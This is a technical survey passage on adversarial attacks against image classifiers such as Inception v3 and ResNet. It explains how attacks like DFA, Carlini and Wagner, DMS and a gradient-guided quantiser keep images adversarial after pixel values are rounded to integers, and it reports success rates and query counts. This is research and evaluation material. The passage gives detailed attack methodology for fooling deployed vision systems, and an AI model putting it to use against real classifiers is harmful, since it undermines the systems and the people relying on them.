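| α = 0.01 | Projected gradient descent, MNIST | 2.55 |
| α = 2/255 | Projected gradient descent for training, 2020 | 2 |
| α = 1/255 | Basic iterative method | 1 |
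| α = 0.5/255 | Protection of photographs, 2026 | 0.5 |

Settings written as fractions of 255 are easy to check, while round decimals such as 0.3 and 0.01 rarely equal a whole number of grey levels. Among decimals with one digit after the point, only multiples of 0.2 do, since 0.2 is exactly 51 levels.

### What whole steps cost

An attacker who has to submit an image file can search only integer pixel values without ruling out any image they could submit. The search is harder, though, because whole-number steps are coarse.

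This matters most when the attacker wants a small L2 distortion. A sign step of one grey level changes every value whose gradient isn't zero, so a single step gives an Inception v3 input an L2 distortion of about 518 grey levels. Changing only a tenth of the values by one level would give a much smaller distortion, but sign-step attacks don't search for such changes.

Steps of whole levels can also skip over some integer images. If no gradient is exactly zero, a value that takes ten steps of one level ends up an even number of levels from where it started, unless it reaches a limit on the way. With steps of two levels, it stays an even number of levels from its start until it reaches a limit that is an odd number of levels away. When the budget is one or two levels, each value has only three or five possible settings, which leaves little room for gradual improvement.

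Finally, a fixed step can't shrink as the attack nears its goal. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced APGD, compared it with projected gradient descent at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on MNIST and CIFAR10 networks trained to resist attacks. The fixed-step runs had momentum and 1,000 steps each, but at every step size they tended to level off below the best achievable error. APGD raised the network's error further at every number of steps tested, and almost always fooled the network on more images. With a budget of 8 levels, the four largest step sizes would be whole and the three smallest fractional, so the comparison applies to both kinds. An attacker who gives up adaptive steps to keep whole numbers therefore probably loses some strength against well-defended networks.

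### Fixing the step of a black-box attack

The drawback is much clearer for a black-box attack, which has to estimate the gradient. NES-PGD estimates it by submitting many randomly perturbed copies of the image and measuring how the class probabilities change. It then takes a step of projected gradient descent along the estimate, normally adjusting the step size between iterations. By default, the step can range from 0.01 down to 0.00005, or from 2.55 grey levels down to about 0.01.

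Bu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with three settings. The second-to-last column lists the largest rounding error in any value.

| Budget | Step size | Success rate | True success rate | Largest rounding error (grey levels) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (12.75 levels) | adaptive | 100% | 53% | about 0.5 | 12,470 |
| 10/255 | adaptive | 100% | 47% | about 0.5 | 16,168 |
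| 10/255 | 1/255, fixed | 74% | 73% | 0.16 | 214,552 |

Only the last two rows have the same budget, so they are the fair comparison. Fixing the step at one grey level raised the true success rate from 47% to 73%. It also lowered the success rate before conversion from 100% to 74%, and the attack needed about 13 times as many queries. In a white-box attack, the extra steps would only add computing time. A black-box attacker may have to pay for each query, and 200,000 requests about one photograph are likely to attract attention.

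If all the conditions of the invariant had held, the rounding error in the last row would have been zero apart from arithmetic error, and no successes would have been lost. Something evidently produced non-integer values, perhaps resizing a photograph without rounding, but Bu and colleagues don't explain it. The perturbed copies that NES-PGD submits to estimate the gradient also have non-integer values, so an attacker who can only upload image files would have to round those too.

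The same remedy failed for Bandits, another black-box attack, which reuses what it learned from earlier queries. With the step fixed at 1/255, its true success rate fell from 12% to 11%, and its largest rounding error stayed at about half a grey level. Fixing the step was not enough because other parts of the algorithm still produced fractions.

### DFA: a search among integers only

Bu and colleagues concluded that black-box attackers needed a method designed for integers from the start. Their derivative-free attack (DFA) doesn't use gradients. They note that estimating a single gradient for an Inception v3 input by changing one value at a time takes about 500,000 queries. DFA instead tries whole-number changes and learns from the ones that work best.

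A candidate is a list of whole numbers between −ε and ε, one for each pixel value. DFA adds it to the original image, clips the result to 0–255 and submits the image to the classifier. The attacker needs to know the input format but not the normalisation. DFA then scores the candidate, and lower scores are better. The score is 0 if the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the probability of the target class for a targeted attack, or 1 minus the probability of whichever class is currently second most likely for an untargeted attack.

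The search starts with five random candidates and repeats the following round:

1. Sort the five candidates into the best two and the other three.
2. Copy one of the best two, chosen at random, and pick a few of its values at random (10 for ImageNet, 2 for MNIST).
3. For each picked value, compare it with the values that the three worse candidates have in the same place. If more of them are higher than lower, reduce the upper end of the permitted range. Otherwise, raise the lower end.
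4. Draw a new whole number for that value from the narrowed range.
5. Make three new candidates in this way, restoring the full range after each. Submit them, and keep the best five of the old and new candidates.

Suppose ε is 10, the good candidate has a change of 2 in some place, and the three worse ones have changes of 7, 5 and −4 there. Two of the three are higher than 2, so DFA picks a new upper end at random between 2 and 5, say 4, and draws the new change at random from −10 to 4. The narrower range excludes the side where most of the worse candidates lie, here 7 and 5, but still includes −4.

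Every candidate is an integer image within the L∞ budget, and DFA reports success only when the classifier misclassifies one. Any image it returns as a success is therefore an integer adversarial example that needs no conversion. A failure doesn't prove that no such example exists, because DFA stops after 30,000 rounds or a time limit (30 minutes for an ImageNet photograph).

On ImageNet, DFA saves queries by searching for a change of 100 by 100 pixels and enlarging it to full size, which reduces the number of values from 268,203 to 30,000. But enlarging by interpolation produces fractions, and Bu and colleagues don't describe how they round them. The guarantee still holds if they round before querying the model. The change stays within the budget either way, because interpolation averages numbers between −ε and ε, and rounding can't move an average outside that range when ε is a whole number.

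The main test used 100 ImageNet photographs, Inception v3 and a budget of 10 grey levels. The table compares DFA with two white-box attacks that take whole-number steps, with NES-PGD, and with GenAttack, a black-box attack that uses a genetic algorithm. Each pair of percentages gives the success rate before and after conversion.

| Attack | Access | Untargeted | Targeted | Average queries (untargeted, targeted) |
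|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | white-box | 79%, 79% | 9%, 9% | – |
| Basic iterative method | white-box | 100%, 100% | 99%, 99% | – |
| NES-PGD | black-box | 100%, 77% | 100%, 47% | 4,741, 13,421 |
| GenAttack | black-box | 100%, 93% | 100%, 84% | 4,008, 12,369 |
| DFA | black-box | 99%, 99% | 96%, 96% | 4,746, 12,740 |

DFA does slightly worse than the other black-box attacks before the images are converted to integers, but clearly better afterwards, with a similar number of queries. The query counts favour the other attacks, because they stop as soon as they find a real-valued adversarial example, whether or not it survives rounding. DFA also changed the images less, with a mean squared change less than half that of GenAttack. Its success rate is no higher than that of the basic iterative method, so its advantage over that method is that it needs no access to the network's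 internals.

The comparison warrants some caution because Bu and colleagues designed DFA, ran the tests themselves and left most settings of the other black-box tools at their published values. The target was also the class that the network ranked eleventh, which is probably easier to reach than a random one among 1,000. On MNIST, with 200 images and a budget of 64 levels, DFA succeeded every time, averaging 817 queries for untargeted attacks and 1,593 for targeted ones.

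Bu and colleagues also tried DFA on two defended systems. The first, the winning defence from the NIPS 2017 competition, combines four networks and tries to remove adversarial changes before classifying an image. DFA fooled it on all 100 photographs, using that competition's larger budget of 32 levels. The second was an MNIST network trained to resist attacks and used in a public challenge. DFA fooled it on 10.5% of the 200 images, the same images on which the best white-box attack listed at the time succeeded.

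## The Carlini and Wagner attack: rounding, then a greedy search

Attacks that move in whole grey levels don't need to round their result, but they can't make fine adjustments. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead looks for the smallest real-valued change that produces the target class, then rounds the image. If the rounded image no longer works, a greedy search repairs it by changing one pixel value at a time. They developed the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it fooled the distilled networks on every image.

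### The continuous attack

The L2 version of the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),

where x is the original image with values from 0 to 1, x′ is the attacked image, and c is a positive weight. The function f measures how far the network is from choosing the target class t:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i, before the last layer turns the scores into probabilities. The difference inside the brackets is the margin m with its sign reversed, so f is max(−m, −κ). Raising m lowers f until m reaches κ, after which f stays at −κ.

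Carlini and Wagner chose this function after comparing seven candidates. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, which earlier attacks had favoured. Functions based on probabilities have tiny gradients at the original image and much larger ones near the boundary, about half a million times larger in one measurement. A weight c large enough to change the original image is therefore far too large near the boundary, where distortion no longer has much influence on the search. The target's score, by contrast, changes almost linearly between the original and adversarial images, so a single c can work throughout.

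**Keeping values in range.** An optimiser that changes pixel values freely can push them below 0 or above 1. Clipping them after every step disturbs optimisers that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w, with one entry per pixel value, and set

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. However, the resulting pixel values need not be whole numbers. A stored value of 100 corresponds to w = −0.219, and raising w by 0.01 gives 101.2. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner widen the scale very slightly.

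**Choosing c.** If c is too small, the attack keeps the distortion low but doesn't reach the target class. If c is too large, the first steps take the easiest route to the target class, and the image changes more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though less efficiently. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting distortion was within 5% of the best found in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

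When comparing the seven functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, Rony (2019) criticises the search over c for requiring too much computation and proposes an attack without the two-part objective.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main tests, which puts the attack's result on the boundary. In the example of the linear classifier with four pixels and weights (4, 3, 2, 1), the attack has to reach a score of 4.5. With distortion measured in grey levels, the best change for a small c is c/2 times the weights, which scores 15c. At c = 0.2 the score is 3 and the attack fails. At c = 0.3 the change is (0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.15) and the score is exactly 4.5. Any larger c gives the same change, because f is already at its minimum and changing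 the pixels further would only add distortion.

So κ, not c, determines how far past a flat boundary the attack ends. At κ = 0 it ends on the boundary, where a small numerical difference can change the class. A user of Carlini's code reported different success rates between runs with this setting, according to the titles collected in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / carlini/nn_robust_attacks issues and pull requests*.

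### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 version tries to change as few pixels as possible. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and fixes that pixel at its original value. It repeats this on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful image. The fixed pixels have whole-number values, but the L2 attack gives the others fractional ones.

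Directly minimising the L∞ distance works badly because only the largest change counts. When the optimiser reduces that change, another becomes the largest, and the two can alternate without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a limit τ. They start with τ = 1, the full range of pixel values, and multiply it by 0.9 each time the attack keeps all changes below it.

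These limits aren't whole numbers of grey levels. As τ falls, for example, it passes through 1.62, 1.46 and 1.31 levels. If the attack ends with many values changed by almost 1.46 levels, rounding reduces all those changes to 1, a loss of nearly a third. If the changes end just above 1.5, rounding increases them all to 2, which strengthens the attack but adds distortion.

### How much the attack changes each value

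The table uses the average distances that Carlini and Wagner report for a random target class and spreads each distance over all the values in an image.

| Dataset | Values per image | Average L2 distance | Root-mean-square change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.76 | 16 |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

On ImageNet, the attack typically changes a pixel by less than half a grey level, so rounding removes many of the changes. On MNIST, the typical change is about 16 levels, and the main risk is that the image lies so close to the decision boundary that rounding can move it back across.

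### Rounding and the lattice search

Carlini and Wagner deal with whole numbers in three short paragraphs. They first solve the continuous problem and round each value to the nearest integer, which they expect to "slightly degrade" the result. If they need to restore its quality, they run a greedy search on the lattice of integer images, changing one pixel value at a time. They add that this search "never failed" for any of their attacks, and that all their reported success rates include the conversion. (They don't mention whether the reported distances do.)

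As pseudocode, with the gaps marked, the procedure is:

```
y = round(255 * x')                  # nearest whole number
while classifier(y) != target:
    choose one pixel value y[i]      # rule not specified
    choose up or down                # rule not specified
    move y[i], staying in 0..255     # step size not specified
                                     # (one grey level is the natural reading)
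return y

# Also not specified:
#   may the search change the same value twice?
#   must every change improve the score?
#   does added distortion count against a change?
#   when does the search give up?
```

The loop ends only when the classifier assigns the integer image to the target class, so any image it returns is an integer adversarial example. However, the loop may never end, and the image may exceed a given budget or have more distortion than necessary.

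Bu and colleagues give some of the missing details in later work. They got a version of the attack with this search from Carlini, and they describe the search as repeatedly modifying the pixel with the largest gradient. They compare it to adding a saliency-map attack at the end. Carlini's page for the public code, *Robust Neural Network Attacks*, describes the three attacks in a few lines and doesn't mention the search. In one of the earliest questions about that code listed on Ecosyste.ms, a user asks why saving the adversarial images had damaged the perturbations. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published success rates for integer images should therefore check that their copy of the attack includes the search.

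Using the gradient makes sense because there are so many possible changes to test. An MNIST image has up to 1,568 neighbours on the lattice, since each of its 784 values can go up or down by one, and an Inception v3 input has up to 536,406. Testing them all would require one run of the network per neighbour at every step, whereas a single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every change. The estimate relies on the score changing linearly over a whole grey level, which it may not do.

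### What "greedy" costs in distortion

In the four-pixel example, the result depends on the missing details. Rounding turned the real-valued solution into (1, 0, 0, 0), which scores 4 and falls short by 0.5. The first pixel has the largest gradient, 4, so if the search may change a pixel again, it moves to (2, 0, 0, 0), which scores 8 and succeeds with an L2 length of 2. But (1, 1, 0, 0) also succeeds, with a score of 7 and a length of only 1.41. No shorter integer change works, because it could only change one pixel by one level, which scores at most 4.

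The search adds more distortion than necessary because it chooses changes by score alone. Increasing a change from k to k + 1 levels adds 2k + 1 to the squared L2 distortion, so a second level on the same pixel adds three times as much as a first level on an unchanged pixel. Dividing the gain by the added distortion gives 4/3 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so a search that used this ratio would choose (1, 1, 0, 0). Forbidding repeated changes to a pixel would also work here, but it could leave too few moves when only a few pixels matter.

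Choosing changes by the attack's own objective, distortion plus c times f, can make the search keep an image that fails. At c = 0.3, the smallest weight that worked in the continuous problem, the failed image (1, 0, 0, 0) has an objective of 1 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 1.15, while the successful image (1, 1, 0, 0) has an objective of 2. The search would accept the second change only if c were above 2, because the pixel must now move a full grey level, which adds 1 to the distortion and lowers f by only 0.5.

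The best choice also depends on the norm. For L0, the search should stick to pixels that the attack has already changed, because changing another adds to the count. For L∞, it should prefer values whose change is still smaller than the largest change, which it can alter without increasing the norm. Carlini and Wagner report success with all three attacks but don't describe any such differences.

### How the search can get stuck

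A greedy search can fail even if a solution is only two changes away. Suppose that two pixel values change by a and b grey levels, and that the attack succeeds when

f(a, b) = 1 + a² + b² − 4ab

is zero or less. At (0, 0), f is 1. Changing either value by one level in either direction raises it to 2, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there. Yet changing both values to (1, 1) gives f = 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1, which is a success. The gradient is no help, because it is zero at (0, 0).

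The shortest real-valued solutions in this example have a = b = 0.71 or a = b = −0.71. Rounding the positive one to the nearest integer gives (1, 1), but truncating it gives (0, 0), where the greedy search gets stuck. The example proves only that changing one pixel at a time can be useless when the pixels work in combination, not how often this happens with real networks.

Allowing changes that make the score worse would solve this case. From (0, 0) the search could move to (1, 0), where f is 2, and then to (1, 1). But it could also end up revisiting the same points forever. Take a single value with f(v) = 8(v − ½)² − 1, which is −1 at v = ½ and 1 at both v = 0 and v = 1. A search that uses the gradient to lower f would increase v at 0 and decrease it at 1, so it would move between the two forever. It also could not succeed, since f is positive at every whole number.

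### Does it ever fail in practice?

Bu and colleagues tested Carlini's version of the attack on MNIST, with and without the greedy search. They used both the default setting, which starts the search for c at 0.001 and runs nine rounds, and an alternative that starts at 1 and runs three. Every attack succeeded before conversion to integer pixel values.

| Starting c, rounds | Lattice search | True success rate | Mean squared change | Search steps |
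|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, nine | no | 22.89% | 0.00457 | – |
| 0.001, nine | yes | 99.67% | 0.00460 | infinite (200,000) |
| 1, three | no | 60% | 0.00454 | – |
| 1, three | yes | 100% | 0.00456 | 237 |

The search repaired nearly all the damage, but with the default settings it sometimes failed. The percentages would fit three failures in a test of 900 attacks, such as 100 digits with nine possible targets each.

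The entry "infinite (200,000)" probably means that the search reached a limit of 200,000 steps on these images without success. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and each can change by at most 255 grey levels, so a search that moved one level per step and never reversed a change could take at most 199,920 steps. If each step was one grey level, the search must have reversed some of its changes, and repeatedly making and undoing the same changes is a likely cause of the failures.

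"Never failed" describes Carlini and Wagner's own tests, which used 1,000 images from each dataset, and doesn't guarantee that the method will always work. A failure rate of one in 300 with one setting and zero with another is close to their result, at least for handwritten digits.

The choice of settings mattered more for plain rounding, where it raised the true success rate from 23% to 60%. The rougher search over c produced slightly smaller distortion on average, so larger changes that survive rounding better don't seem to explain the increase. Perhaps the search stops further past the boundary on some images, by too little to show in the average. Bu and colleagues don't investigate this.

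Distortion barely changed because the repairs are tiny compared with the attack. If pixel values were scaled to a range of width 1, a mean squared change of 0.00454 is a root-mean-square change of 17 grey levels, close to the 16 in Carlini and Wagner's own tests. The squared changes across a whole image then add up to about 231,000. If the search changed 237 values that the attack had left alone by one level each, it would add 237 to that total, or 0.1%. The measured increase was about 0.4%, so the search must have changed some values that the attack had already altered.

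In another test, on 200 MNIST images and a different network, LeNet-1, the attack with the search succeeded on every image after conversion, whether untargeted or targeted. Without the search, it succeeded on 88% of images when untargeted and 75% when targeted. The search may not explain the whole difference, because the attack without it may have been the L∞ version, while the attack with it was the L2 version.

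Bu and colleagues could not run the search on ImageNet because the code available to them covered only MNIST. The search therefore has no independent test on photographs, where rounding does the most harm. The search also needs the network's gradient at every step, which makes it hard to use in a black-box attack.

### Asking for a larger margin

An attacker can also prevent rounding damage by setting κ above 0, which makes the attack end some way past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner introduced κ for a different purpose, to produce adversarial examples that also fool other networks. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at about κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network required κ = 40.

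Bu and colleagues tried three values of κ on ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, without the lattice search. The attack always succeeded before conversion. The last two columns are calculations that assume the network's input scale has a width of 1. The last column also uses the same model as the earlier table on small changes.

| κ | True success rate | Mean squared change | Root-mean-square change (grey levels) | Effect on the margin that remains after rounding |
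|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.00000151 | 0.31 | 71% |
| 15 | 99% | 0.00000588 | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 100% | 0.0000127 | 0.91 | 100% |

At κ = 0, the attack has no margin to spare and rounding removes more than a quarter of its effect, so it is no surprise that nine in ten images fail. At κ = 15, the larger changes survive almost in full, and the margin covers any loss. A higher κ therefore helps in two ways at once. The price is that the average change doubles at κ = 15 and nearly triples at κ = 30, although it stays below one grey level. (If the scale had a width of 2, as in some versions of Inception v3, all the changes in grey levels would be half as large.)

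The three changes are almost evenly spaced. Each additional 15 points of margin adds about 0.3 of a grey level to the change, as expected if the boundary is roughly flat. This spacing also suggests that the target class was about 15 points behind at the start.

On the same rough model, a κ of about 3 would make up for the effect lost to rounding on an average image. Images differ, so an attacker would want a higher κ, but 15 is probably more than necessary. Bu and colleagues tested no values in between.

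Under the model, the lattice search would need about 16,000 single changes to repair the average photograph at κ = 0, compared with 237 on MNIST. These changes would raise the L2 distortion of the rounded image by about a quarter. Most would restore changes of just under half a level that rounding had erased. A κ of about 3 would produce nearly the same image without a search, as would a different rule for which values to round up or down.

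An attacker has to choose κ for each network, because networks differ in the scale of their scores. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the ten scores from their MNIST networks, and the sum averaged 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. A margin of 15 would be enormous for the first network but slight for the second. The simplest way to choose κ is to round the adversarial images and count how many still work.

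Raising κ also doesn't help if the attack can't reach the higher value. ZOO is a black-box version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that estimates gradients by querying the network. In tests by Bu and colleagues with κ = 0, it succeeded on 58% of the photographs before conversion and 6% after. With κ = 15 or 30, it found no adversarial examples.

The L∞ version they tested had no κ setting. With a budget of 10 grey levels on Inception v3, it succeeded on every photograph before conversion, but after conversion its success rate fell to 68% for untargeted attacks and 24% for targeted ones. The L∞ attack could include a margin, since it also minimises a function f of the scores and could use the one with κ. An attacker using the unmodified code would have to round the images more carefully or repair them after rounding.

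## Choosing the rounding direction of each pixel

An attacker with white-box access can choose whether to round each pixel value up or down. This can often prevent the damage that a greedy search would otherwise have to repair after rounding. A value of 100.45, for example, can become 100 or 101. If none of an image's n values is a whole number, there are 2ⁿ integer images to choose from. That is 16 for an image with four pixel values, and a number with about 80,700 digits for an Inception v3 input. Rounding to the nearest integer picks the candidate closest to the attacked image without using the classifier, so it can pick one that fails even if many others would succeed. The attacker can't test them all, but can use the gradient to guide the choice.

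### Rounding every value in the helpful direction

The simplest rule rounds a value up if raising it increases the margin, and down if lowering it does. Let g again be the gradient of the margin and q the rounding error. The margin changes by approximately g₁q₁ + … + gₙqₙ, and under this rule no term is negative. As long as the approximation holds, rounding can't undo a successful attack. If the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each value moves half a level on average and the margin rises by about ½‖g‖₁, which is also the most that rounding to nearest could lower it.

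The drawback is that distortion increases. In the four-pixel example, the attack's change of (0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.15) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises its L2 length from 0.82 to 2. The rounded change has a score of 10, more than twice the 4.5 that the attack needs.

Bu and colleagues tried the rule on four white-box attacks whose settings can't easily prevent the discretization problem. They included L-BFGS, an early distortion-minimising attack named after its optimiser, and DeepXplore, which looks for images on which several networks disagree.

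| Attack | Success before conversion | True success, default conversion | True success, rounding by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% | 36% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| DeepXplore | 65% | 28% | 37% |

The mean squared error grew by a factor of 1.9 on average, which corresponds to an L2 distortion about 1.4 times as large. Bu and colleagues compare the rule to running one more step of the fast gradient sign method after the attack. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, the rule did less well than raising κ to 15, which brought the true success rate to 99%.

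If the linear approximation were accurate, the last column would match the first. DeepFool still lost 64 of its 100 successes, so the approximation probably failed badly there. With evenly spread fractions, the rule moves an Inception v3 input by an L2 distance of about 300 grey levels, twice as far as rounding to nearest does and far enough that the gradient can change a lot.

An experiment by Bonnet and colleagues suggests how quickly the gradient changes. They applied the same rounding rule to images from the fast gradient sign method on ResNet-18, with ε below one grey level. If the gradient had kept its signs between the original image and the attacked one, every value would have moved a full level. Instead, the root-mean-square change clustered around 0.7, or 1/√2, which means that the rule returned about half the values to their original levels, as one would expect if the signs at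 the two images were unrelated.

### DMS: a further step if the first one fails

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, developed a similar method in two stages. (The letters stand for "Do More Steps".) The first stage, DMS-AI, calculates the gradient of the network's error at the attacked image and rounds each value up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. (Their formula measures the error against the adversarial class, which taken literally would weaken the attack. Their results only make sense if the error refers to the original class.)

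If the rounded image fails, a second stage called DMS-AS changes some values by a whole level. It uses integrated gradients, a technique that divides the difference between a network's outputs for two images among the pixel values. The technique averages the gradient along the straight line between the images and multiplies the average by the difference in each value. DMS-AS compares the rounded image with a copy in which every value is one level higher, picks the 20% of values with the best scores and raises them by one. It then does the same with a darker copy and lowers 20% of the values.

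For an Inception v3 input, each pass changes about 53,600 values at once. A greedy search would take that many steps, but it could stop as soon as the image became adversarial. DMS-AS can exceed an L∞ budget, even a whole-number one, because it clips the result only to the range from 0 to 255.

The table shows how many adversarial examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack still worked after each kind of conversion, for ImageNet photographs.

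| Conversion | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest | 24.59% | 27.21% | 33.71% |
| Always down | 82.00% | 78.95% | 75.32% |
| Always up | 81.37% | 79.20% | 74.05% |
| DMS-AI | 96.32% | 96.53% | 92.67% |
| DMS, both stages | 97.59% | 98.07% | 95.49% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the first stage. Among the plain conversions, always rounding down did about as well as always rounding up, so the overall brightness of the image can't have mattered much. Both did far better than rounding to nearest. This fits the idea that rounding to nearest fails because it erases small changes, since rounding in a fixed direction erases only about half of them and enlarges the rest to a full level. An attacker without a gradient may therefore do better by truncating a low-distortion attack than by rounding it to nearest, though the distortion will be larger.

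For the six tested attacks that follow the gradient step by step, plain conversion preserved 85% to 99% of the ImageNet examples, and DMS-AI preserved at least 99%.

Zhu and colleagues also used DMS on transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes the image on one network and submits it to another. DMS beat all three plain conversions in 854 of 864 comparisons for images made on Inception v3 or Inception v4, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gradient that guides the rounding comes from the attacker's own network and may not suit the target.

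### Moving only the most useful values

Rounding every pixel value in the direction that helps the attack adds far more margin than most attacks need. Bonnet and colleagues' quantiser adds only enough margin to fool the network, drawn from the pixel values that add the most margin for the least distortion.

Let uⱼ be the attack's change to value j, and eⱼ the whole-number change that replaces it, which is uⱼ rounded either down or up. The quantiser minimises

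(e₁² + … + eₙ²) − λ(g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ).

The first bracket is the squared L2 distortion, the second estimates the effect on the margin, and λ sets the weight of the margin. (The original paper writes the margin as a loss with the opposite sign and measures it in probabilities, but the rule is the same.) Each value contributes its own term to both sums, so the quantiser can round each value separately. It makes n choices between two numbers instead of comparing 2ⁿ images.

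Write c for uⱼ rounded up, so that the options are c and c − 1. Compared with rounding down, rounding up adds c² − (c − 1)² = 2c − 1 to the squared distortion and gains λgⱼ. The rule is therefore:

round up if λgⱼ ≥ 2c − 1, and down otherwise.

At λ = 0, this rounds every change towards zero, which gives the least distortion but erases all changes smaller than one level. As λ grows, only the sign of gⱼ matters, and every value is rounded in the direction that helps the attack.

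For intermediate values of λ, a pixel value changed by less than one level moves a full level if its gradient has the same sign as the change and a magnitude above 1/λ. Otherwise it returns to its original value. The size of the change has no effect, so the quantiser treats changes of 0.05 and 0.95 alike, whereas rounding to nearest depends only on the size.

**Finding λ.** Each value switches from one option to the other when λ passes the threshold (2c − 1)/gⱼ. In the tests, this threshold was negative for about a quarter of the values. For these, one option was better for both distortion and margin, so λ made no difference. The quantiser sorts the remaining thresholds and uses a binary search to find the smallest λ that produces a misclassified image. Each step of the search runs the real network, and ImageNet images needed at most 18 runs.

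The linear approximation could replace these runs, but it is often poor for ordinary networks, so Bonnet and colleagues use it only to decide which values should move first. Any image that the search accepts is an integer adversarial example, because the network has just misclassified it. The search can still miss one, because the quantiser stops if the largest λ fails, even though a smaller λ, which moves fewer values, might have worked on a real network.

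In the four-pixel example, with weights (4, 3, 2, 1), every change is upward and below one level, so the thresholds are ¼, ⅓, ½ and 1. At λ = ¼ the first pixel moves, but the score of 4 is too low. At λ = ⅓ the second pixel also moves. The result, (1, 1, 0, 0), is the shortest integer change that works, with a length of 1.41. When all changes are smaller than one level, each value that moves adds exactly 1 to the squared distortion, so starting with the largest gradients is optimal for a linear classifier.

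**Equal gradients.** If all four weights are 2.5, the shortest real-valued change that reaches 4.5 is 0.45 for every pixel, and all four thresholds equal 0.4. No pixel moves when λ is below 0.4, and all four move when it reaches 0.4, giving (1, 1, 1, 1) with a length of 2. Moving any two pixels would score 5 and succeed with a length of 1.41, but no value of λ moves only two. The quantiser can find that solution only if it breaks ties, for instance by moving tied values one at a time in any order. Exact ties should be rare in real networks, and even slightly different gradients avoid the problem.

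### Results on ordinary and robust networks

Bonnet and colleagues tested the quantiser on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-18, the fast gradient sign method worked better with the quantiser than without any rounding. Its success rate was 10 percentage points higher at a root-mean-square change of 0.4 grey levels. This improvement is possible because the quantiser can leave the less useful pixel values unchanged. On the deeper ResNet-50, the method alone needed an ε above one grey level to fool the network on 90% of images, but with the quantiser it passed 90% at a root-mean-square change of half a level.

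More refined attacks became slightly less effective on ResNet-18, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. A plausible reason is that these attacks differ mainly in how finely they adjust each value, and the quantiser discards adjustments smaller than one level.

Rounding to help the attack increased the distortion for few values. After an L2 version of projected gradient descent on the ordinary ResNet-50, the quantiser rounded 30.2% of the values in the direction that helps the attack. This direction also reduced the distortion for 26.5% of all values, so it increased the distortion for only 3.7%. On the ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, it increased the distortion for 16.7%.

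The next table gives the root-mean-square change in grey levels for the four photographs on which rounding to nearest had failed in every case but one.

| Photograph | ResNet-50, to nearest | ResNet-50, quantiser | Robust ResNet-50, to nearest | Robust ResNet-50, quantiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 | 0.32 | 7.16 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31 | 0.51 | 9.84 | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33 | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
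| School bus | 0.33 | 0.45 | 12.06 | 11.82 |

With the quantiser, all eight images fooled their network. On the ordinary network, this took more distortion than rounding to nearest, which had erased changes that the attack needed. On the robust network, it took slightly less. The attack there changes pixels by many levels, so the quantiser can round most of the changes towards the original, reducing each by up to one level, and still keep the image across the decision boundary.

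### More than two options per value

Rounding each of the n values in the attack's result up or down gives 2ⁿ candidates, which may not include the best integer image. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) therefore considers d neighbouring integers for each value, which gives dⁿ candidates. With d = 4, a change of 0.3 can become −1, 0, 1 or 2.

They also replaced plain distortion with a cost from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images. This cost is lower in textured areas than in smooth ones because changes there are harder to detect. In a scheme called MiPod, the cost of changing value j by e levels is e²/σⱼ², where σⱼ² estimates how much the image naturally varies at that point. The best real-valued change is then λgⱼσⱼ²/2, where g is again the gradient of the margin. The attacker rounds this to the nearest integer and, if it lies outside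 the d options, takes the closest one. The formulas in the paper have the opposite sign to its linear approximation, apparently by mistake. A scheme called GINA also lowers the cost of a change that goes in the same direction as the changes around it and in the other colour channels.

The table shows results for projected gradient descent against two versions of the image classifier EfficientNet-b0. Each pair lists the result for the ordinary network first, then the result for a version trained on adversarial images. SRNet is a neural network for finding hidden messages. Bonnet and colleagues trained it to detect attacked images and adjusted it to raise a false alarm on 5% of untouched ones.

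| Cost | Options per value | Success rate | Average L2 distortion (grey levels) | Detected by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distortion | 2 | 88.0%, 71.8% | 84, 112 | 93.3%, 87.5% |
| MiPod | 2 | 87.9%, 71.8% | 100, 124 | 84.0%, 76.1% |
| MiPod | 4 | 88.2%, 72.2% | 114, 137 | 82.6%, 67.5% |
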